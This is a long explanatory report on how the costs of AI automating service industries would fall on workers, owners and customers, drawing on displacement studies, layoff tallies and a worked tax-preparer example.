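# Who bears the transition costs when AI automates whole service industries

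## What transition costs are and how far AI has displaced service work

Transition costs are the losses that come with switching to a new way of producing a good or service, whether or not society as a whole ends up better off. When telephone companies installed automatic exchanges, callers got quicker connections, and the operators who had connected calls by hand lost their jobs. Publishers of printed encyclopedias later lost their buyers to software, and newspapers lost their classified advertising to websites. American manufacturing towns lost factory jobs to imports from China in the 2000s. Buyers gained in all these cases, usually a little each. The losses fell on a much smaller number of workers, shareholders and lenders, and on the towns and public budgets that depended on the old industry.

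Artificial intelligence could also automate whole service industries, such as customer support, but it had not done so in any sizeable industry by December 2026. Evidence on who would bear the transition costs therefore has to come from earlier cases of automation, early statistics about AI and jobs, and economic models, which are not equally reliable.

### Losses that somebody gains and losses that nobody gains

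Suppose a travel agency's customers start booking their flights online, and one of its agents loses her job and spends six months looking for another. Her lost pay is a transition cost, and so is the money the owner spent on a booking system that nobody will buy second-hand.

Some transition costs are transfers, meaning that one party's loss is another's equal gain. If the agency cuts its booking fee from $40 to $25 to keep a customer, the owner loses $15, the customer gains $15, and society is no poorer. Other transition costs are resource losses, which nobody else gains. The agent's six months out of work are an example, because the work she would have done never gets done. Unemployment benefit moves part of her loss to taxpayers but does not recover that work.

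Economists call the final division of a loss or gain its incidence. The person who first incurs a loss is often not the one who ends up bearing it. Suppose the agency's landlord lowers the rent by $500 a month to keep the shop occupied. The landlord now bears $500 of the owner's monthly loss. If the owner had cut wages by that amount instead, the staff would bear it.

Adding up all the private losses overstates the cost to society, because some of them are transfers, which are matched by gains elsewhere. But counting only the net cost is also a mistake, because it hides the losses of individual workers. A worker whose pay falls by $20,000 is still that much worse off when thousands of customers gain the same total amount through slightly lower prices, even though the two cancel out in the national sum.

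### Two ways an industry loses its jobs

The telephone companies bought the automatic exchanges themselves. They kept their subscribers and wires, and no longer had to pay someone to connect each call. Callers might have received much of that saving through competition or price regulation, but the owners still had a business, and it was often better than before.

Encyclopedia publishers and newspapers, by contrast, lost customers to outside products. Microsoft released Encarta, an encyclopedia on CD-ROM, in 1993, and Craigslist let people post classified advertisements online, mostly for free. Both the old firms and the jobs in them declined as a result.

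The two routes may feel much the same to a laid-off worker, but they are very different for owners. A company is worth the profits that investors expect from it, and when customers leave, it loses revenue but still has to meet its debts, leases and pension promises. Printing presses and a trained sales force are worth little to buyers in other trades, so the owners cannot recover their losses by selling them. Shareholders lose first, followed by lenders if the remaining assets do not cover the debt. Much of this lost wealth is a transfer to readers and advertisers, who keep the money they used to pay the company.

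AI could affect an industry in either way. A call-centre contractor that installs AI agents and keeps its clients is in the same position as the telephone companies. If the clients instead cancel the contract and buy the AI directly from its developer, the contractor's shareholders lose as well as its staff.

### AI exposure and the comparison built on it

To look for effects on employment, researchers first need a way to identify which jobs AI could affect. AI exposure measures how many of a job's tasks AI could do. *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies by the campaign group TechEquity, describes the usual method. Researchers split a job into tasks, ask whether an AI tool could do each one as well as an expert, and count the tasks it could. An AI model often makes the judgement.

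The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its own classification of occupations by AI exposure alongside its 2025–35 employment projections. TechInformed reported that BLS staff combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do in theory, and two record what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The classification has four groups, and the most exposed group contains 206 detailed occupations.

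Employment in a highly exposed occupation can grow or shrink. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in that top group, yet BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers. A tool that does part of a job may let a firm manage with fewer people, or it may make the service so much cheaper or better that the firm sells more of it and still needs its staff. TechEquity objects that exposure studies tend to assume the first outcome and to treat a job as a list of separate tasks when the tasks depend on one another. TechEquity is an advocacy group, but BLS attaches much the same warning to its own categories, which do not separate automation from assistance.

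Most studies of AI and jobs, like many of those on trade and earlier automation, go on to compare two groups over time. Researchers take the change among exposed workers or places and subtract the change among similar unexposed ones:

relative effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shock. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the shock.

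Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, applied the method to US household survey data for June, July and August 2026. They compared recent graduates' unemployment rate with its level in earlier summers and with the rates for older graduates and for people of a similar age without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment, which added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate. However, the comparison with older graduates would miss any harm AI did equally to both groups.

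All studies that use this method share that weakness, which is why they cannot give a national total. Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 unexposed ones. Ten workers leave the first group and find newly created work in the second, so the counts become 90 and 110. The formula gives a relative effect of minus 20, although total employment has not changed. If AI also depresses spending everywhere and each group then loses five jobs, the relative effect is still minus 20, but total employment has fallen by ten. Any effect AI has on both groups equally cancels out in the subtraction. To estimate the national effect, economists have to add a model of how wages, prices and spending respond, so the result depends partly on that model.

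### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

The figures that most often reach the headlines come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off staff find new work. It publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to September 2026, employers cited AI in 120,136 announced cuts, about 21% of all cuts and more than any other reason, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reported only 1,265 more in October. In November the count jumped to 20,992, or 28% of all cuts that month, bringing the total for the year so far to 142,393, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026).

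Employers cited AI for 160% more job cuts in January to November 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The share of all cuts attributed to AI grew even faster, from about 5% to 21%, because total cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put all announced cuts for those eleven months at 692,510, down 41% from 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where the mass layoffs of 2025 had ended.

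These numbers are also small beside ordinary job loss. Statisticians usually define a displaced worker as someone who loses a job because the employer closes, cuts the post or lacks work. The US government's survey counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025. Over the same period, employers cited AI as a reason for roughly 72,000 announced job cuts, about 1% as many.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic can present the correction as modernisation, which may appeal to investors. TechEquity found earnings calls and financial filings in which companies gave reasons other than AI for their cuts, often in the same quarter that their executives were citing AI to journalists. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, told Cameron that AI often seems to serve as a "convenient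 boogey-man" for cuts that chief executives already wanted. Announced cuts are also only plans, and many of the jobs may exist for years yet. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Tallies of cuts also leave out the people the same companies are hiring.

The tally can just as easily be too low, because an employer that stops filling vacancies has no layoff to announce. Reduced hiring seems to be a large part of what is happening. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that US unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster. Stanford researchers using payroll records likewise attributed the shortfall of young workers in exposed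 jobs mainly to weaker hiring.

The count is least reliable when an outside product takes a company's customers. A newspaper that lost its classified ads to Craigslist laid people off because advertising revenue had fallen, and its managers could truthfully have blamed the market. Employers cited market and economic conditions for a third of the cuts in November 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of those employers were losing business to someone else's AI.

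The November figures do show a change in which employers cite AI for job cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed to consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record and slightly above the total for November 2008.

### Displacement by December 2026

Official statistics had not shown widespread displacement across the country. *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4%. One month of job losses is also weak evidence of AI's effect on employment.

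In June, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. The International Labour Organization, the UN labour agency, concluded the same month that large-scale displacement remained limited, although the way work is organised was changing. The economist J.C. Punongbayan summarised both findings in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an article prompted by continued job growth in Philippine outsourcing. He cautioned that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Both points apply well beyond the Philippines. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's researchers repeated their analysis on 14 October and again found no connection.

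National figures that show little change can hide losses in particular groups, as appears to have happened in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts unemployment insurance claims by how exposed the claimant's old occupation is to AI. Unlike layoff announcements, each claim comes from someone who has lost work. Through May 2026, claims from exposed occupations did not surge statewide, but they rose after late 2022 and stayed high among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. The timing fits both AI and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom, and claims data alone cannot separate the two. In September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4% on one measure of exposure and 9% on another.

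Among large service occupations, a decline is easiest to see in customer service. Employment of US customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in the Daily Herald. The BLS projects a fall of 141,800 over the whole decade to 2035. The two figures come from different BLS programmes and are not exactly comparable, and some of the one-year drop may have nothing to do with AI. Still, the projection looks cautious. The BLS paper *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency assumes technological progress in line with historical experience and adjusts for new technologies only on convincing evidence. If AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did, the projection will understate the decline.

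Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs read the evidence similarly. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that they see damage in a few industries, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. They have also found that workers displaced from exposed jobs take about a month longer than others to find new work. But the bank's economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to appear. They expect employers to keep hiring and firing little through that year, with larger displacement afterwards. They also warned that the full effect might stay hidden until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply, most of all after productivity booms, and did not recover.

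## Why losses fall on skills and capital that cannot move

According to the specific-factors argument in economics, when an industry loses its customers, the losses fall on the skills and capital that would earn much less anywhere else. A receptionist at a failing encyclopedia publisher could probably find similar work at similar pay, but a salesman who had spent twenty years selling encyclopedias door to door probably could not. Layoff tallies and unemployment claims don't show this difference because they count only how many people lose jobs.

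### The argument step by step

A specific asset is a skill, machine, brand or building that is worth more in its present use than in any other. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) called the difference between its value in that use and its value in the next best use a quasi-rent. If a baker pays $3,000 a month for a shop with a built-in oven, and the next-highest bidder, a bookseller, would pay $2,000, the quasi-rent is $1,000 a month. Similarly, if a worker earns $60,000 a year and could earn $45,000 in another industry, $15,000 of her pay is a quasi-rent that depends on her present industry.

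That extra income comes out of what customers pay. If a cheaper rival forces bread prices down, the baker can ask for a lower rent, and the landlord will accept $2,500 because that is still more than the bookseller offers. Once the baker can't pay even $2,000, the landlord lets the shop to the bookseller, so he loses at most $1,000 a month. A landlord whose shop suited both tenants equally well would lose nothing.

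Economists developed the argument to study trade. The textbook chapter *Factor Endowments and Trade I* describes a country that makes food with land and labour, and clothing with capital and labour. Workers can switch industries, but land and capital cannot. When the country opens to trade, the price of clothing rises by 40% while the price of food stays the same. Clothing makers hire workers away from farms until both industries pay the same wage, which is higher than before, but by less than 40%. The owners of clothing capital gain more than 40% because their product sells for more and each machine has more workers. Landowners lose because they pay more for labour and have fewer workers. Workers can now buy more food but less clothing, so they may be about as well off as before.

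If AI undercuts a service, its specialised staff and equipment are in the same position as landowners in the textbook model, whose land cannot move to another industry. But the model treats all labour as interchangeable and fully employed, so whether it describes real workers depends on how specific their skills are and how easily they find other work.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 tax preparers complete a million households' tax returns each year at $100 each. Of the industry's $100 million in revenue, $60 million pays wages. Each preparer earns $60,000 and could earn $45,000 in other office work, so $15 million of the wage bill depends on skill at preparing tax returns. The owners receive $25 million from their premises, equipment, client lists and brand names, which could earn $10 million a year in other uses. The remaining $15 million buys electricity and other inputs from suppliers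 who could sell them elsewhere at the same price.

An AI service then offers to do the same returns at its cost of $20 each. The old firms can't match that price because they would have to pay at least $45 million to keep their workers, $10 million to keep their premises and equipment in use, and $15 million for inputs, which comes to $70 a return. They close, and customers save $80 million a year. The workers and the owners each lose $15 million, and the suppliers lose nothing.

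Society gains $50 million a year, because labour, premises and supplies worth $70 million go to other uses while the AI service uses only $20 million of resources. The other $30 million of the customers' savings is a transfer from the old workers and owners.

If the AI supplier has no close competitor and charges $60 a return, half of the customers' savings go to the supplier instead, and the former workers and owners are no better off.

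| Yearly gain or loss, $ million | AI priced at $20 a return | AI priced at $60 a return |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | +80 | +40 |
| AI supplier | 0 | +40 |
| Workers | −15 | −15 |
| Owners | −15 | −15 |
| Society | +50 | +50 |

These figures hold only if customers buy a million returns whatever the price. Some households that fill in their own forms might pay $20 for the service but not $60, so the higher price would also reduce society's gain.

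The old workers and owners lose the same amount in both cases because both prices are below $70. If the AI service cost $85, the old firms could cut their price to match and stay open. Customers would save $15 million, which the workers and owners would lose between them. Nobody would change jobs, and society would gain nothing overall. How the two groups split the loss would depend on bargaining. The owners could try to take all of it out of wages, since a preparer on $45,000 would have no better offer elsewhere, but a strong union might push most of it onto the owners.

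*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik 2026) sets out a model in which a supplier's pricing power affects workers differently. It assumes that AI can perfectly replace one group of workers and that employers use both while AI is spreading. Employers will then pay those workers no more than the AI costs, so the wage equals the price of AI. A monopoly supplier charges more than competing suppliers would, which slows adoption and keeps the wage higher, but the economy produces less. A higher AI price would help the tax preparers in this way only if it were above $70 a return, where their firms could still compete.

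### How much capital is worth elsewhere

Resale prices give some idea of how closely physical capital is tied to one use. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, studied equipment sales at three aerospace plants in southern California that wound down after the Cold War. They estimated that the equipment was worth, on average, 28 cents for each dollar it would have cost to replace. More specialised equipment sold at a bigger discount. They also describe a wind tunnel that could produce 270-mile-per-hour winds. Its new owner, a company outside aerospace, rented it to customers such as bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only low speeds.

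Other aerospace companies paid more for the equipment than outsiders did. They bought about a quarter of it, a share roughly 30 times their industry's share of all equipment investment. The rest went to a wide range of industries, so even highly specialised capital had some use outside its original industry.

Service companies' property and equipment also appear to lose much of their value. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma collected estimates from about 400 US bankruptcy cases of what each company's assets would fetch if it closed. In the average industry, property and equipment would fetch 35% of their book value (cost less depreciation). The figure was 31% in business services, 24% in communications and 15% in education. The owners in the invented example keep $10 million of their $25 million, or 40%, which is close to the average. The comparison is loose because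 Kermani and Ma measured resale value against book value rather than against what the assets were earning.

Many service firms own little equipment and depend more on brands, software and client lists. Kermani and Ma put the average recovery rate on such intangible assets at 25% of book value, but Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, argue that this is far too high. Accounting rules generally leave a brand or client list out of book value if the company built it itself, but the estimated sale proceeds can still include it. This produced a recovery rate of 421% for AMR, the parent of American Airlines. When Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of what companies had spent building these assets, AMR's rate fell to 89% and the average across industries fell below 3%. Their estimate counts 30% of selling and administrative costs as investment, which is only a rule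 of thumb, but the correction is so large that a more careful estimate would probably still give a low recovery rate.

AI might also hit every firm in an industry at once, leaving few buyers who could make full use of their assets. *Does Industry-Wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms?* found that creditors recover less from a failed company when the rest of its industry is in trouble too, particularly if other industries can't easily use its assets.

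### Whether skills are specific

Pay tends to rise with a worker's years at a firm. If those raises rewarded only knowledge of that firm, every worker would lose them when it closed. Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, tested this with US surveys of displaced workers. Among those who found another job in the same industry, workers who had spent longer with their old employer were still paid more, by about as much as seniority usually adds. Among those who changed industry, workers with more experience lost more pay by switching. Neal concluded that employers pay for some skills that are useful throughout an industry but not outside it.

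*Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* supports Neal's conclusion. An earlier study had found that ten years with the same employer raised pay by about 25%. That return almost vanished once the analysis accounted for total experience in the industry.

However, people who change industry often change occupation too, so industry experience may partly reflect experience in an occupation. *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2009) separated the two and found that five years in an occupation went with 12% to 20% higher wages. Time in the industry or with the employer mattered relatively little once occupational experience was accounted for. For someone earning $60,000, that premium is worth about $6,400 to $10,000 a year. The $15,000 in the example is more than five years' experience would explain, though a preparer with a longer career might have that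 much to lose. Some of the premium may also reflect selection, since people who are good at an occupation are more likely to stay in it. *Industry- and occupation-specific human capital*, a study of workers whose firms had closed, also found that skills were more specific to occupations than to industries, and that workers who changed both had the largest pay cuts.

Occupation is a rough measure of skills, because two jobs with different titles can require much the same ones. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, scored jobs on four basic skills and compared the jobs displaced workers lost with the ones they found. Pay losses followed the change in skills more closely than the change in industry or occupation. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, found that workers usually move to occupations with similar tasks, and that their skills are more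 portable than earlier research had suggested. Even so, task-specific skills accounted for up to 52% of wage growth.

Together, these studies suggest that a worker's losses depend on whether jobs disappear in one industry or across their whole occupation. When Encarta took customers from encyclopedia publishers, a publisher's accountant could do accounts for another company. If AI did the accounts at every company, the accountant's experience would lose value everywhere. Displaced workers normally look first in neighbouring occupations, but these often involve similar tasks, and AI might be able to do many of those as well.

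Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a strong union, an unusually generous employer or a job that happens to suit them. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found considerable support for the skills explanation but could not rule out others. A preparer whose extra $15,000 came from a union contract would still lose that money. The cause matters more for the remedy, because retraining can replace a lost skill but not a union contract.

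### When moving is not an escape

The hypothetical preparers lose only $15,000 each because another employer will pay them $45,000. If AI also reduces the demand for office workers, or if too many displaced preparers apply for the same jobs, that employer might offer only $40,000. Each preparer would then lose $20,000, and people already in those jobs might have to accept lower pay too.

Workers in Jackson and Kanik's model can move freely between tasks and never become unemployed, but those AI can replace still lose because their pay is tied to the price of AI. Their pay falls as AI gets cheaper, regardless of how many of them it displaces. Workers who can build AI gain the most. In the simplest version of the model, where only they produce AI, each doubling of its productivity doubles their wages relative to those of replaceable workers. These results assume that AI is a perfect substitute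 for a whole class of labour, but they still show why mobility protects workers only if AI has not reduced pay in the jobs they could move to.

Moving also takes time. The textbook page *Dynamic Income Redistribution and Trade* compares models in which no labour or capital can leave an industry, some can, and all can. Economists often treat these models as stages of adjustment. At first, almost everyone in the declining industry is stuck and loses. Later, workers find other jobs while specialised equipment stays behind. Moving uses up resources too. The economist Michael Mussa modelled an economy in which shifting capital between industries takes labour that could otherwise have produced goods.

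Suppose each tax preparer spends a year looking for a new job. The preparers lose their full $60 million in wages that year instead of $15 million. The extra $45 million is a resource loss, which cuts society's gain for the year from $50 million to $5 million. If the owners' premises and equipment also stand empty all year, society loses another $10 million and ends the year $5 million worse off. Delays like this happened at the aerospace plants that Ramey and Shapiro studied, which took several years to wind down operations and sell their equipment.

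### Adding up losses over several years

A loss that recurs every year is hard to compare with one that happens once. Economists convert both into present values, which count future money for less because money in hand today could earn interest. For an equal amount at the end of each year, the annuity formula gives:

present value = yearly amount × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate and *n* is the number of years. At 5%, $1 a year for ten years has a present value of $7.72.

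With the AI service priced at $20 a return, the customers' savings over ten years are worth about $618 million today, or $618 per household. The owners lose about $116 million. The workers lose $116 million in lower pay and $43 million from the year out of work, a total of $159 million, or about $159,000 per preparer. Society still gains about $343 million, assuming the owners' assets go to other uses straight away.

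The size of the loss depends heavily on the choice of ten years. Over thirty years, a young preparer would lose about $273,000, if her skill premium would otherwise have lasted that long. One who planned to retire in five years would lose about $108,000 if she found another job after the first year. If she never worked again, she would lose five years of full salary, worth about $260,000. The customers' savings have no natural end date, so their total keeps growing after most of the former workers would have retired.

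### Why equal losses hurt unequally

The owners and workers in the example each lose $15 million a year as a group, but the effect on individuals may be very different. If 100,000 shareholders own the tax firms, they lose an average of $150 each. They probably also own shares in many other companies, possibly including the AI supplier. With AI priced at $60 a return, the supplier gains $40 million, so an investor who owned the same percentage of the supplier and the old firms would gain overall.

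A preparer loses $15,000, a quarter of her salary. She can't spread her risk by working in several occupations at once, or by selling a share of her future pay to invest in someone else's career. She could have chosen broader training, but she might have earned less. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research suggesting that general training makes it easier to leave an occupation, while specialised training pays better for people who stay. Marrying someone in a different line of work spreads the household's risk a little.

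A worker with savings can also cope better with the same loss, because they can keep paying the rent and turn down a bad job offer. In a Danish study that Manning and Aguirre cite, households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the lost income, and savings cushioned much of the rest. Manning and Aguirre combined data on workers' savings, age, location and transferable skills to estimate how well each US occupation could cope with job loss. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, were in the bottom quarter for ability to adapt. These estimates are averages for each occupation, so they miss individuals with no savings in well-paid fields.

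Unlike shareholders, small-business owners can lose more than workers do. If 100 families owned the tax firms instead of 100,000 shareholders, each family would lose $150,000 a year, ten times as much as an employee. The families may be richer than the employee, but many small owners have most of their savings in the business, and some have put up their home as security for its loans. A self-employed preparer loses income from both her work and her capital. Suppose she earns $60,000 for her work and $25,000 from her office and client list, and could get $45,000 and $10,000 elsewhere. Her income falls from $85,000 to $55,000, a loss of 35%, compared with 25% for an employee.

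## How much displaced workers lose

The tax preparers' loss of a quarter of their pay is a hypothetical figure, but it is close to what long-serving workers in Pennsylvania lost after mass layoffs in the early 1980s. In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that five years after these workers left their jobs, their yearly losses still equaled about 25% of their earlier earnings. Studies of workers affected by new technology give a much wider range of losses. In some of them the jobs disappeared slowly, and some include people who never lost a job in their averages.

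### Measuring the loss

A displaced worker's loss is the gap between what she earns and what she would have earned if she had kept her job. Nobody can observe the second amount, so Jacobson and colleagues estimated it from the earnings of people who kept their jobs. They used Pennsylvania's wage records from 1974 to 1986 for workers who had been with the same employer since at least 1974. The displaced workers had left firms whose employment fell at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. The comparison workers stayed with one employer throughout.

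The workers displaced at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79, in 1987 dollars, or $2,804 less than the comparison workers. By 1986 the gap had widened to $8,008. Under the difference-in-differences method, which researchers now also use for AI, the estimated loss for 1986 is the increase in that gap, about $5,200. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the loss at only $2,108, because it leaves out the raises the comparison workers received.

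Jacobson and colleagues then combined everyone displaced between 1980 and 1986. Earnings began to slip about three years before the workers left, partly because of temporary layoffs. In the first year afterwards, the workers earned $9,676 less than expected, a loss of about 40% of their 1979 pay. By the fifth year the loss had shrunk to $6,575, or 27%, but it had hardly changed since the third year, so there was little sign that earnings would ever catch up. If the workers kept losing about $6,000 a year until they were 65, the present value of their losses would be about $80,000, more than three years of their old pay.

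Most displaced workers have less to lose than the Pennsylvania workers, since only about 18% of Americans displaced in those years had been in their jobs as long. The losses are also measured against a high standard, because everyone in the comparison group kept the same job until at least the end of 1986, while some of the displaced workers would probably have quit or lost their jobs later anyway. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?* notes that a few later studies cast doubt on whether job loss itself causes such large and lasting losses.

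Jacobson and colleagues probably underestimate the losses. They excluded about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left shrinking firms, because those workers never appeared in the state's wage records again and might have been out of work, self-employed or living in another state. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

Three-quarters of the displaced workers came from manufacturing, but the study also covers services. In the fifth year, workers from wholesale and retail trade were losing 29% of their old pay, and those from transport, communications and utilities 33%. The loss was 14% in professional, business and entertainment services and under 4% in finance, insurance and property. The last two figures offer only limited reassurance about the office workers most exposed to AI, because each comes from only about 200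 people and employment in finance was growing quickly at the time.

### Time out of work, lower pay and repeated job loss

Yearly earnings are hours worked multiplied by hourly pay, so a displaced worker can lose earnings through fewer hours, lower pay, or both. A worker who would have earned $60,000 by working 2,000 hours at $30 an hour might, after losing her job, work 1,800 hours at $25 and earn $45,000. The $5 pay cut over 2,000 hours accounts for $10,000 of her loss, and the 200 missing hours at her new rate account for the other $5,000.

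In Pennsylvania, time out of work explains a fairly small part of the $80,000 loss. Workers had lost about $20,000 by 18 months after separation, when nearly all of them had found steady jobs, so unemployment accounts for at most about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest came from lower pay in the new job, which unemployment benefit doesn't cover because it stops when the job starts.

The Pennsylvania records did not include hours, so they cannot show whether people earned less because of lower hourly pay or shorter weeks. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) uses data on both for workers displaced during the Great Recession. Their hourly pay dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered slowly at best, which explained most of the lost earnings. Leaving an unusually generous employer accounted for only 11% of the loss. Lachowska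 and colleagues think the main causes are the loss of specific skills and of a job that suited the worker unusually well.

Displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania who left manufacturing were still losing 38% of their old pay in the fifth year after losing their jobs, compared with 17% for those who found another job in the same narrow industry. The second group could presumably still use most of what they knew about the trade, so some of the pay they lost may have come from a union contract or years of seniority with one firm.

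New jobs are also often less secure. Figueiredo and colleagues, whose study Manning and Aguirre review, found that displacement reduced the probability of permanent employment by 19% within a year and by 12% after five years. Someone who loses a second job spends more time searching and has to start again at the bottom of another employer's pay scale. These effects already appear in yearly earnings data as fewer hours and lower pay, so repeated job loss is not a separate loss to add to those two.

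### When a job needs new skills

Workers displaced from occupations where technology is changing quickly take larger pay cuts. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured technological change in each US occupation by how much more often online job adverts asked for computer or software skills in 2017 than in 2007. They combined this measure with the government's survey of displaced workers and estimated that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

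A worker's skills can go out of date without affecting her pay until she needs a new job. An architect might draw plans the same way for fifteen years because her employer is happy with them. If the firm closes, other practices may want people who can use newer design software. She can still get work in an occupation that uses her old skills, but it pays less.

Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) supports this account. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in computer requirements, roughly the difference between an average occupation and a fast-changing one, was associated with about 3.4% lower pay after displacement. The effect was about the same for workers who found a new job within seven weeks as for those who took longer, which suggests that their skills had become outdated while they were still employed. Among workers who changed occupation, nearly 80% of the most exposed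 moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30% of the least exposed.

Age and education made little difference to the size of this effect, which is a little surprising because younger workers and graduates might be expected to have newer skills. But the study compares pay before and after displacement, so it leaves out people who did not find work again, and age could matter more for them.

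The occupations in this study were changing rather than disappearing. On average, those that added the most computer requirements kept the same share of employment, and their pay rose faster than pay in other occupations. A displaced architect who learned the software could return to a well-paid profession. If AI took over most of the drawing, an architect who learned to use it might still not be rehired, because firms would need fewer architects.

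Workers also appear to lose more when their occupation is shrinking. The economist Sarah Bana used the same survey to compare US workers displaced from different occupations in the same state and year. Those from shrinking occupations were out of work longer and earned less when they found a job.

### When one employer automates

Workers have lost much less when a single firm automated. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) studied Dutch companies between 2000 and 2016. The companies' accounts record what they paid outside specialists for automation, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The researchers looked for years in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its total costs, was at least three times its usual level.

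They followed workers who had been at these firms for at least three years and compared them with similar workers at firms that automated at least five years later. Firms that never had such a burst of spending would have been a poor comparison because they tended to grow more slowly anyway.

Workers at the automating firms lost about 1% of their yearly pay in the year of the investment, rising to 3% four years later. Over the five years, their losses totaled 10% of one year's earnings, or about €4,000. Bessen and colleagues put the total at 9% in the version they published in 2025. The Pennsylvania workers lost more than a full year's pay over a similar period.

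The Dutch losses came mainly from days without work, about 13 extra days per worker over the five years. Bessen and colleagues found no strong evidence that daily pay fell for people who were employed. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. The losses were larger for older workers and at smaller firms. Investment in ordinary computers did not cause such losses.

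The American and Dutch results can both be right. A cashier whose supermarket installs self-service checkouts can still work a till at another supermarket, at much the same wage. Braxton and Taska studied changes across whole occupations, where a displaced worker faces the new requirements wherever she applies.

### When an occupation shrinks over decades

Swedish workers whose whole occupation declined also had fairly small losses on average, but the decline took a generation. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used official US career guides to find occupations, such as typist and telephone operator, in which American employment had fallen by more than 25% since the mid-1980s. They matched these occupations to Swedish records and followed people from 1985, when they were aged 25 to 36, until 2013.

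Workers who started in a declining occupation earned about 5% less over 28 years than people of the same sex and a similar age, education, location and starting pay. They also spent about six months less in work. When Edin and colleagues compared them only with people in similar occupations and industries, the earnings loss fell to about 2%.

The researchers regard the estimated loss of 2% to 5% as an upper limit, because workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology, which would widen the gap between the two groups. But the comparison could miss some of the harm. If typists took secretarial jobs and pushed down secretaries' pay, the typists' relative loss would look smaller. Leaving out closely related occupations raised the estimates slightly, to between 3% and 6%.

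Lower-paid workers lost more than the average. Those in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range in 1985 lost 8% to 11% of their later earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues suggest that more capable workers find it easier to change occupation, so a fast typist might become a good cashier sooner than a slow one. Across all workers in declining occupations, unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for just under a tenth.

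### Why slow decline costs less than a sudden layoff

A 5% loss over 28 years adds up to about 1.4 years of average pay. If the Pennsylvania workers had lost $6,000 a year for the same length of time, they would have given up nearly seven years of their 1979 pay. Part of the difference is that everyone in the Pennsylvania group left a shrinking firm, whereas the Swedish group includes people who kept their jobs or moved to better ones. If one worker in five was laid off and permanently lost a quarter of their pay, and the other four lost nothing, the average loss would also be 5%. Some laid-off Swedish workers could therefore have lost as much as the Pennsylvania workers, even though the Swedish average was much smaller.

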